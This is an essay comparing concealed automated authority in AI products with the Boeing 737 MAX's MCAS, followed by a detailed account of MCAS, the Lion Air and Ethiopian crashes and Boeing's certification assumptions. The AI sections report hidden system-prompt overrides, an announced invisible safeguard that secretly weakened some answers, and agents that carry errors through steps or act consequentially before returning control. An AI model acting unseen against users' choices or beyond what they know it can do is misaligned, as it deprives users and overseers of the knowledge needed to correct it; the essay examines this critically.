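# Hidden automated authority in AI products and agents, compared with the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS

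## The question, and the parts of an AI product that can act unseen

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated that the nose was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that MCAS read only one such sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings triggered nose-down commands that the crews could not overcome. The crashes killed 346 people, and nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed before the first one.

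AI companies now sell products with a power loosely similar to that of MCAS. Software between a person and a chatbot can send a question to a model other than the one the person picked. An agent, meaning a model connected to tools, can delete files or place orders over many steps. Hidden automated authority is the power of an automated system to act against or in place of a person's choice when that person does not know it can.

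When does an AI product or agent repeat what made MCAS dangerous, rather than only look similar? Concealment alone doesn't show this, because much harmless software runs out of sight. MCAS combined six features: it overrode the pilots, they did not know about it, nothing cross-checked its input, it resumed after they countered it, its safety depended on an assumed response from them, and no working indicator showed them what was wrong. A product with only one of these features may be irritating or dishonest but still very different from MCAS.

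### Earlier uses of the comparison

Several writers have already compared MCAS with AI. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, plotted technologies by degree of automation and degree of human control to challenge the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with little human control, which he accepts because people have no time to intervene and because he expects designers to test such devices extensively. He calls the region beyond them "excessive automation" and gives MCAS as an example, citing its single sensor, its omission from the manual and the lack of training in switching to manual override.

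He also claims, without giving evidence, that the designers left MCAS out of the manual because they believed it could not fail. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020), which reconstructs Boeing's position as a set of promises, gives a different reason: pilots who did not know of MCAS had no use for the information, and adding it risked overloading them in the cockpit.

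In the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid wrote that Boeing may never have thought of MCAS as autonomous, but that in effect it was, since it made decisions about stall without involving the pilots. For him the central problem is handover, when a person has to take control back from a machine. Pilots need knowledge and time to do that, and if they ought to override a system, its designers must make sure they can. McDermid wrote before investigators had finished both accident reports, and he did not assign blame. His argument applies fairly well to AI products because it depends on what the person knows and can do, and hardly at all on how the software works inside.

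*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) went further, drawing lessons from MCAS for the most advanced AI systems, but it is less careful. It groups MCAS with "AI-driven" control systems, then, about a page later, calls it a "static rule-based system". It attributes the failure partly to goal misgeneralization, which it defines as a system misapplying *learned* objectives in new situations, but MCAS had learned nothing. It also says that MCAS could activate repeatedly "without human override", then that manual overrides took excessive force, which is a different problem. These flaws don't undermine its observation that the design did not allow for the time pilots normally need to respond.

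The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* classes the crashes as an AI incident. A second entry, *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), bases this classification on the fact that MCAS made automated decisions from sensor data. These labels deserve little weight because, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the news events and write the summaries. Both entries also warn against reporting them as the organisation's official view.

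Whether MCAS counts as AI is open to dispute. It was fixed-rule software that activated when the sensor reading passed a threshold. The OECD defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and readers can disagree about whether applying a threshold counts as inferring. The AI Incident Database entry *Crashes with Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS)* calls it "unclear" whether MCAS used machine learning or sophisticated rules. The comparison doesn't depend on the answer, because hidden automated authority concerns what a system is allowed to do and who knows about it, and a system running a simple rule can have as much of that authority as a neural network.

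### What a request passes through

MCAS was a single function with one purpose, while a commercial AI product is a chain of components, often run by two or more companies. Any component can change what a person gets.

Suppose a supermarket offers a recipe assistant built on an AI company's model. A shopper asks it to plan five family dinners, say whether garlic kept in oil is still safe to eat, and order any missing ingredients. The supermarket is invented, but companies already use each kind of mechanism described here.

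**System prompt.** The model receives instructions from other people before it receives the shopper's words. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an order of precedence in which the model's developer comes first, then the business that deploys the product, then the user. In the paper's example, the developer asks for a helpful assistant and the deployer asks for healthy recipes. Either can override the user, and these overrides "remain largely invisible to end-users". So the shopper who wanted lasagne may get a lentil version without learning that the supermarket asked for healthy recipes. Another line in the prompt could steer every recipe towards the supermarket's own brands.

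The supermarket may not know the instructions either. Most developers keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct their models not to reveal them, according to *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026). Others publish some prompts voluntarily, sometimes after public pressure. Providers can also rewrite the instructions at short notice, often as a quick fix for a new problem, as *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes. The same dinner request can therefore be handled under different instructions from one day to the next.

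A **classifier** is a model that sorts messages into categories, such as "safe" and "possibly dangerous". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its safety classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests in areas such as biology, where misuse could be catastrophic. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers also review memory, files, web search results and content from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. For example, garlic in oil can harbour the bacterium that causes botulism. Anthropic intends everyday health questions to go through, but a recipe page that discusses the toxin in detail could conceivably trigger a badly tuned classifier, and the user would then get a vaguer answer from a weaker model.

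In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice when this switch happens and a label showing which model answered. The conversation then stays on the weaker model. If the user switches back, the same safeguard may activate again for as long as the original request remains in the conversation, much as MCAS could activate repeatedly. But the user can see this happening and can edit the message or turn off automatic switching. With automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The resemblance to MCAS is therefore mostly superficial, though it would be considerably closer without the notice and the setting.

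**Router.** A product with several models needs a way to choose between them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit wish from the user. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions took over. Such a router might well treat the dinner request as easy and send all of it, including the garlic question, to the fast model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, so the same request could later go to a different model.

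OpenAI published all this on launch day, including a description of the router in a technical document. Fortune (2025) reported that many users still assumed GPT-5 was a single model.

A company can also change the behaviour of the model itself while the name on the screen stays the same. In June 2026, Anthropic announced such a measure for Claude Fable 5, to hinder people trying to build competing frontier models. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog, which stated that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable 5 would not hand over to another model. Willison also listed the methods, which were prompt modification (changing the text the model receives), steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its output in a particular direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (retraining a small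 set of weights). Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Under Anthropic's policy, an engineer designing AI chips could have received a deliberately weakened answer under the usual model name, with no refusal or label. A request for a dinner plan would never have triggered this. Of all the parts in the chain, this one most resembles MCAS in concealing an action as it happens. Unlike MCAS, the policy had been disclosed, though only inside a 319-page system card, and a poor answer about chip design does not cause a plane crash.

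Anthropic reversed the decision within days. The revised text of its *System Card* (2026) describes a visible fallback to an Opus model instead. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company apologised and said it had originally chosen an invisible safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner with few false positives. Invisibility does help against someone trying to get round the rules, but anyone wrongly flagged has no reason to suspect the answer or look for a better one.

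**Tools.** So far the shopper has received only text. With tools, the assistant can fill a basket, pay for it or cancel last week's order. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, describes how an agent can carry a mistake through several steps without revealing it, and return control only after it has begun or completed something consequential. If the assistant gets the family's size wrong in the first step, the recipes, quantities and payment will all reflect that error, and the shopper may not find out until the groceries are delivered.

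**Logs.** A log has no power over the request, but people need it to find out later what happened. Shneiderman compares audit trails to flight data recorders, which have served civil aviation well. An AI product's records usually go to the business that runs it. According to Anthropic's system card, when a business connects its software to Claude through the programming interface (API), a flagged request is blocked by default and the response includes a reason; if the business has opted in to automatic fallback, the response data record the change of model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* adds that a refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error. A supermarket whose software checks only for errors could therefore miss a refusal, and the shopper has no access to the response data.

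### Who goes without notice

The shopper is the user, and most writing on transparency is about users. The supermarket is the deploying business, which may know more than its customers about some layers but not others. It wrote one system prompt and has probably never seen the developer's. Outsiders are people who never chose to use the agent but whose systems or property it touches. If the assistant orders from a farm shop down the road and enters the wrong address in its web form, the farmer is an outsider and has no screen on which a notice could appear.

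The same event can be disclosed to one of these groups and hidden from another. The ten-step scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978 helps describe the difference, although Shneiderman, who reprints it, dislikes its implication that more automation always means less human control. At step 7, the computer acts and then necessarily informs the human. At step 8 it informs the human only if asked, at step 9 only if it decides to, and at step 10 it ignores the human altogether. Anthropic's apps label the fallback, which puts it at step 7. Through the API, the same fallback is closer to step 8 for the supermarket, because its programmers have to look for the record. If they don't pass that information on, the fallback is at step 10 for the shopper.

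The analysis tends to overlook people other than the product's users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for reproducing open-source code "without attribution or notifying users of license requirements", and treats this as a failure towards users. The programmers who wrote and licensed that code were not notified either.

The 737 MAX had all three groups: pilots were the users, airlines were the deploying businesses, and passengers had no say. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* describes a promise from Boeing to the US Federal Aviation Administration that pilots need not know about MCAS. Only selected Boeing engineers and agency specialists were party to that promise. The airlines got a different one, that pilots used to the previous 737 would find the MAX flew the same way and would need no face-to-face retraining.

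## How MCAS worked, and what happened on three flights

Boeing gave the 737 MAX engines with larger fans than those on earlier 737s, and mounted them higher and further forward so that they would clear the ground. Early in the design, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack and medium speed, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

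The angle of attack (AoA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pilots expect to pull harder on the control column as they get closer to a stall, but a nose that rises by itself reduces that resistance. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, MCAS was meant to make column force build up better and reduce the tendency to pitch up in manoeuvres outside normal flying. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and, according to the Indonesian report quoted in Bellamy (2019), raised the most it could command to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement.

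The stabilizer matters because it is the larger of the two surfaces that control pitch. Pulling the column moves only the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. An electric motor tilts the stabilizer, and pilots use it to trim the aircraft, which means setting the tail so that the nose holds steady without anyone pushing or pulling the column. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in one-degree units, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down and zero marking the end of the range. Lion Air 610 taxied out with the trim at 6.6 units.

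### What set MCAS off

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in this order:

1. The pilots are flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the wing flaps fully retracted. Flaps are out for take-off, so MCAS cannot act until the crew retracts them.
2. The flight control computer in charge receives an AoA reading above a threshold, which varies with speed.
3. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depends on the reading and the speed, up to 2.5 degrees.
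4. If the reading drops far enough, MCAS moves the stabilizer back to where it was.
5. If a pilot presses the trim switches, MCAS stops and resets. If the reading is still high five seconds later, it issues a new command.

With a faulty sensor, the reading never drops, so step 4 never happens and step 5 repeats. This is reassertion, in which an automated system resumes an action after a person has countered it. The 2.5-degree limit offered little protection because it applied to each command separately. Every time a pilot trimmed against MCAS, the system reset and could command another 2.5 degrees.

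MCAS depended on one sensor because of how Boeing divided the work between two computers. The aircraft had an AoA vane on each side of the nose, and each vane supplied the computer on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, starting with the left one after power-up and then alternating. MCAS did not compare the two vanes, even though the other one was working, so a bad left vane could affect one flight but not the next. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to require both sensors to agree.

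The same vane also supplied the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and the aircraft used the AoA to correct its airspeed and altitude readings. A single wrong angle could therefore shake the captain's column and make the two pilots' instruments disagree before MCAS activated. A high reading also made the column heavier to pull. The crew had to work out which of these symptoms mattered without an alert that the vanes disagreed, and the Lion Air crews did not know MCAS existed.

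### What the pilots could stop

The **trim switches** on each control wheel interrupted MCAS immediately and could reverse what it had done, but they could not keep it off for more than about five seconds.

The **cutout switches**, on the console between the pilots, did keep MCAS off. Moving either one to "cutout" removed power from the trim motor. But the pilots' own electric trim used the same motor, so they lost that too and had to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer. No switch disabled MCAS and left the pilots their electric trim.

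Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS, although it would have stopped other unwanted nose-down trim. On every 737, pulling the column opens a switch that stops the stabilizer from moving the opposite way. According to KNKT, Boeing had to change this for MCAS, which was designed to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling up. The software disabled the switch while MCAS was active. The column still moved the elevators, so a pilot could hold the nose up by force for a while, but the stabilizer kept moving.

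This removed a protection that had worked without pilots having to diagnose the problem. Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), an analysis on an aviation blog, argues that Boeing had assumed the column switch would hold any unwanted movement to about 0.6 units. KNKT found that the Lion Air crew was reacting to the growing weight of the column, not to MCAS, according to findings reproduced by AirInsight. The crew first responded by pulling back on the column, and KNKT considered their delay in using the trim switches understandable.

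Extending the flaps also stopped MCAS, which worked only with the flaps up. A crew that had never heard of MCAS had no reason to extend the flaps to stop it.

### How partial corrections add up

With the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer faster than the pilots' switches did. In the last minute of Lion Air 610, according to KNKT's log, MCAS took the stabilizer from 3.4 units to 1.3 in eight seconds, or about 0.26 units a second. Satcom Guru's *737 MCAS failure is option* (2018), an unofficial analysis written within weeks of the crash, puts the rate at 0.27. Earlier in the flight, the log has eight seconds of nose-up trim from the pilots' switches raising the stabilizer from 4.67 units to 6.27, which is 0.2 units a second. A pilot therefore needed about four seconds on the switch to undo three seconds of MCAS.

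The next cycle on that flight shows the effect. The stabilizer was at 6.27 units when MCAS ran for seven seconds at 0.27 units a second, moving it about 1.9 units nose-down. The captain promptly responded with six seconds of nose-up trim, which recovered 1.2 units. That should have left the stabilizer at 5.58 units, and the recorder shows 5.59, though a match this close is partly luck because the log gives only whole seconds. The captain had held the switch almost as long as MCAS had run, but the stabilizer was still about 0.7 units further nose-down than before.

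Now suppose a pilot lets MCAS run to its limit each time, which takes a little over nine seconds, and then trims up for five seconds. MCAS removes 2.5 units and the pilot restores 1.0. After a five-second pause, the cycle starts again.

| MCAS command | Trim at start (units) | Trim after MCAS | Time since first command began | Trim after pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 3.5 | 9 seconds | 4.5 |
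| Second | 4.5 | 2.0 | 29 seconds | 3.0 |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.5 | 48 seconds | 1.5 |

The aircraft loses 1.5 units of trim per cycle, and a fourth command would run the stabilizer to the end of its range. If the pilot held the switch for 12.5 seconds each time, the aircraft would lose no trim and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Boeing had assumed that crews would fully re-trim after each activation, according to a review by several aviation authorities that Satcom Guru quotes. The example is simplified, because MCAS did not always use its full 2.5 degrees, but the last minute of Lion Air 610 followed a similar pattern.

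### The replacement sensor

The Lion Air aircraft was about two and a half months old. From 26 October 2018, warning flags replaced the captain's airspeed and altitude readings on several flights. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and cleared fault messages, but the flags came back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left AoA sensor.

Laboratory tests later confirmed that the old sensor was broken. One of its two coils had an intermittent break and did not work properly below about 60°C. The aircraft could detect this kind of fault, and it displayed flags in place of the affected readings. The replacement sensor's wiring was sound, but its angle readings were off by 21 degrees. The aircraft could not recognise this error, so the recorder shows no sensor failure on the next two flights.

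The replacement sensor was second-hand, from another airline's 737. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had fitted a new vane, calibrated the unit and recorded satisfactory tests in November 2017. The Denpasar engineer had to test it on the aircraft without the recommended equipment. He used an approved alternative, which was to move the vane to three positions and read the angle on a computer at each one, but he did not write the readings down.

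One of the photographs he gave investigators carried a time from before the sensor reached Denpasar, and others showed a different aircraft. AVweb's *Lion Air* reports that KNKT could not determine whether he had tested the sensor properly.

### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The captain's column shook from the moment the nose lifted until the end of the flight. The captain compared his instruments with the standby display, concluded that the readings on his side were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report* points out that this left him free to watch. When the first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold, the captain could see that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down and that the trim switches stopped it.

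A third person was in the cockpit, and Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design certification* (2019) describes that person's presence as apparently crucial. After the three discussed the problem, the captain used the cutout switches. The recorder shows electric trim stopping at about 10,000 feet. At about 17,000 feet he restored power, the nose-down commands resumed, and he cut the power again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, well over an hour.

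They had found the right remedy for a system they had never heard of. Procedure then required them to land as soon as possible, but they continued to Jakarta with the column shaking. The captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a light about column feel. He did not report the shaking, the nose-down trim or his use of the cutout switches.

Because of those omissions, the mechanics looked in the wrong place. They flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft at 02:30. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance procedure for disagreeing AoA sensors could have fixed the fault. The aircraft had no working alert to direct anyone to that procedure, but the mechanics might have looked harder if the shaking column and the runaway trim had been reported.

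### Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018

The next crew took off at 06:20. The captain was 31, had more than 6,000 flying hours and told his colleague that he had flu. The first officer was 41, had more than 5,000 hours and had received a 4 a.m. call about a schedule change. Before departure, the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the previous flight's problems.

The captain's column started shaking at lift-off, and the two AoA readings stayed about 21 degrees apart until the end. About a minute into the flight, the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer needed more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist.

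In the meantime, the crew retracted the flaps and MCAS ran for about ten seconds, taking the trim from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain called for flaps again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not act with the flaps out, so the crew had stopped it for nearly two minutes, probably without realising. The recorder shows other automatic trim in that period, mostly in bursts of a second or two. The crew then retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed at 06:25:27.

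Over about the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed against it. Their corrections brought the stabilizer back to between about 4.5 and 6.3 units, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Because the corrections worked, the crew may not have recognized the problem. The runaway stabilizer procedure would have led them to the cutout switches, but the trim stopped whenever they pressed a trim switch, which doesn't normally happen in a runaway. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the airspeed checklist aloud and answering a controller who kept changing the aircraft's heading. The captain also called an engineer from the cabin to look, though the engineer had said before departure that he was not qualified on the MAX.

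At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The trim stood at 5.4 units. MCAS then ran for eight seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for one. Over about the next 45 seconds, MCAS ran for about 16 seconds more, against nine seconds of nose-up trim. The trim fell to 0.3 units, while the first officer's pull on the column rose from 65 pounds to 93. He said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was speaking to a controller about altitude, answered that it was okay. The recording stopped at 06:31:54, and all 189 people on board died.

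The NTSB counts more than 20 automatic nose-down inputs in the final six minutes, and KNKT at least 26. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but it also identified the crew's failure to recognise a runaway stabilizer and the distraction caused by alerts and radio calls. According to its summary of the training records, an examiner wrote in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, and another told him in 2018 to improve his situational awareness. The captain had passed every check, though one assessor wanted better teamwork from him. These weaknesses help to explain the last minute, when a pilot who had not been countering the nose-down trim suddenly had to, but they don't explain why the trim needed countering.

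### Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019

Less than five months later, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left AoA reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a general caution light came on. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS ran for nine seconds.

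The captain trimmed the nose up about three seconds after MCAS stopped, but reversed only part of its movement. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS ran again. This time he reversed all of the new movement, but the aircraft remained out of trim because he had not fully reversed the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and, judging from the recorder, used them.

They had therefore done what the Lion Air crew had done on the evening of 28 October, but cutting the power left the stabilizer where it was. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two very brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches. The stabilizer moved in response, which it could do only with power restored, so the NTSB infers that the switches were no longer in cutout. Someone may well have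 wanted electric trim to relieve the load, but restoring it for the pilots also restored it for MCAS. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS commanded nose-down again, and the aircraft began the final dive that killed all 157 people on board.

Investigators still disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS following a false AoA reading. The American investigators had commented on a draft, and when the bureau left their comments out of the final report, NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. A month later, NTSB (2023) published more comments and repeated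 its complaint that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. The French investigators also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian 302 final report*.

Both sides had national interests at stake, since the airline was Ethiopian and the manufacturer American. The American criticism has some merit, because a partial correction and the apparent return of electric power both affected what happened. But a full account of the crew's conduct would not excuse the design. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month inquiry, rejects any single cause and blames faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and weak oversight by the regulator.

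The evening flight to Jakarta is the best evidence that a crew could survive the failure, but that crew had an extra person in the cockpit and a captain with his hands free. According to the NTSB, the three crews responded differently, and none of them, including the one that landed, did what Boeing had assumed pilots would do.

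## What Boeing assumed, left out and later changed

Boeing's assumption about pilots helped determine how much protection MCAS needed. During certification, a manufacturer lists the ways a system could fail and gives each failure a hazard classification of minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. More severe classifications carry stricter design requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Boeing used "major" for a failure that should rarely happen and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

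Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as one command allowed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that rating was too low to require a second sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would have made the single sensor very hard to defend. The committee quotes FAA guidance, from a circular on smaller aircraft, that rules out any design in which the failure of one component would be catastrophic.

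### How an unintended activation came to be "major"

Boeing explained its reasoning to the NTSB in 2019. It ran roughly like this:

1. MCAS activates when it should not and pushes the nose down.
2. The pilots notice, because the trim wheel turns, the flight path changes and the column gets heavier.
3. They return to level flight with the column alone or with the trim switches.
4. If the movement continues, they recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes the cutout switches.
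5. The failure has therefore cost them some effort but not control of the aircraft, so it is major.

Most of this argument is about the pilots. If they react slowly or do something else first, the conclusion no longer follows, even though the software is the same.

These assumptions had a basis in FAA guidance, which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would immediately relieve heavy force on the control column, so that the force would not last "for any significant duration". Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. They are reasonable for a pilot who has one problem and can identify it.

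Boeing also ran tests in an engineering simulator, but these left out most of what made the real failure confusing. Engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. Nobody simulated a faulty AoA sensor, so the column did not shake and no airspeed or altitude warnings appeared. Boeing told the NTSB that the tests were meant to study how pilots responded to the stabilizer's movement, whatever its cause.

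This was not a fair simplification, because on all three flights the bad sensor triggered MCAS and also set off those other alerts, each pointing to a different problem. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor Boeing's written assessment considered how the combined alerts might affect which procedure pilots tried first. On Lion Air 610, the captain asked for the airspeed checklist.

### Four seconds

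Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unexpected MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer and deal with it within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. The guidance put reaction time at three seconds, which leaves about one second to recognise the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators whose findings the House committee quotes, found no studies supporting the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents can take much longer.

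| Case | What the pilots did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's assumption | Recognise a runaway and complete the procedure | 4 seconds |
| Boeing simulator, 2012, one test pilot | Recognised and reacted to the runaway, with help from a colleague | About 4 seconds |
| Boeing simulator, 2012, another test pilot | Used the cutout switches | More than 10 seconds |
| Denpasar to Jakarta | Trimmed against MCAS, then used the cutout switches | After several commands, the first lasting 10 seconds |
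| Lion Air 610 | Trimmed against MCAS but did not cut the power | More than 20 commands |
| Ethiopian 302 | Trimmed against MCAS, then used the cutout switches | First trim input about 12 seconds after MCAS began; cutout after the second command |

Boeing had evidence from its own 2012 tests that four seconds was optimistic. Its pilots faced a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, a certification manoeuvre flown at a high angle of attack. The pilot who was slower to respond found the result catastrophic, because by then it was impossible to stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing recorded this in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, alongside a note that a typical response took about four seconds. It told the committee that it could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA. The MAX programme's two most senior managers said they had not known about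 the result.

The tests showed how much the rating depended on the pilots. In a wind-up turn, Boeing rated the failure hazardous if trained pilots worked together and responded in the typical time, and catastrophic if they took more than ten seconds. Ten seconds was not a general limit, because a wind-up turn is much harsher than an ordinary climb, and all three crews were still flying after a first MCAS command that lasted nine or ten seconds.

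The engineer who wrote up the tests in November 2012 asked two test pilots whether crews who were trained on the system, or knew about it, would respond quickly enough to justify a "hazardous" rating. The alternative was to "step up to catastrophic", on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the problem in time. Boeing continued to assume a prompt response, and later removed information about the system from the manual that might have made one more likely.

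### More power for MCAS

MCAS could originally act only at higher speeds, in conditions airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far. Boeing had pilots repeat the hazard assessment in a simulator and, according to the NTSB, left the classification unchanged.

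The programme's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, told the House committee's staff in a 2020 interview that he had approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. The engineers who knew about these two features had been asking questions about them.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of a single AoA sensor could affect MCAS, or whether "some checking" took place. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen if the AoA reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately".

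That same month, a test pilot reported as a problem that MCAS was working against his attempts to trim. When an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could "fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened in both crashes.

At a meeting on 22 June 2016, participants agreed that a false AoA reading could trigger MCAS, but expected other systems, such as the shaking column, to react to it too. They considered MCAS "small in comparison" and decided it didn't need a redesign. So Boeing's engineers knew that a bad sensor would produce several alerts at once, and found this reassuring. The simulator tests never showed what it was like for a pilot to face those alerts together.

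Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated MCAS activations and judged them no worse than a single one. It said the reasons were in an email about that discussion, not in the formal certification records. The judgment holds only if the pilot fully undoes each command before the next one arrives. When Indonesian investigators let MCAS run twice in a simulator without countering it, the control column became too heavy to move.

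### How MCAS disappeared from the manual

Boeing employees had been looking for ways to say less about MCAS since at least 2013. The company wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need no more than "Level B" training to fly the MAX. Level B involves lectures or computer lessons, followed by a test, and requires no simulator. In May 2013 Teal listed the risks to this goal, including an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

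Later that month, employees met to discuss what to call the system. According to an entry in Boeing's compliance database, the problem was that "every new buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training. The minutes recorded a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Employees would still call it MCAS among themselves but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. The Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests in that area agreed.

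Boeing disputes this reading. It told the House committee that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, and that its staff had repeatedly described the system to regulators and customers, sometimes as new. A July 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines gives this some support. Two of its slides covered MCAS and explained that the system moved the stabilizer by itself. But they described the weaker version, and Southwest's pilots' union says its members did not know about MCAS until after the Lion Air crash.

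At 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers met to approve the stronger MCAS. At 11:16 its chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual and the training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

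Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that the manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft and no more than is useful to them. This is a reasonable concern, since an airliner has far more systems than a pilot can usefully study. But the 2013 minutes are about cost and certification and don't mention overloading pilots. The committee's staff wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had simply judged badly, but the pilots were equally uninformed either way.

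Boeing also considered a warning light for MCAS. A design memo from November 2012 included a mock-up of the light on the flight control panel, but Boeing later dropped it. Boeing told Congress that an existing light, for Speed Trim failures, did the same job. The MCAS light would have been of limited use on the three flights, because it was meant to come on when MCAS failed to activate, and MCAS was activating far too much. But a pilot who saw "MCAS" on the panel would at least have known to ask about it.

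An internal email from May 2014 shows how the light affected the hazard classification. It rated a failure of MCAS to work as minor if the crew received an indication and major if they did not. The writer then wondered whether Boeing could leave the indication out, because "what would the crew do?"

### Did Boeing break the rules?

Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had approved MCAS. Its draft report, which it never finished, found gaps in the information Boeing had supplied but no "noncompliances".

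The House committee's majority staff argued that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the rules themselves were inadequate. Their report is partisan and calls for some caution, particularly where the staff guess at motives, but this argument doesn't depend on motives. The NTSB reached a similar view from the engineering side. It pointed out that federal rules require a safety analysis to consider the warnings a crew receives, though it did not accuse Boeing of a violation. It was also concerned that other aircraft designs might rest on the same assumptions.

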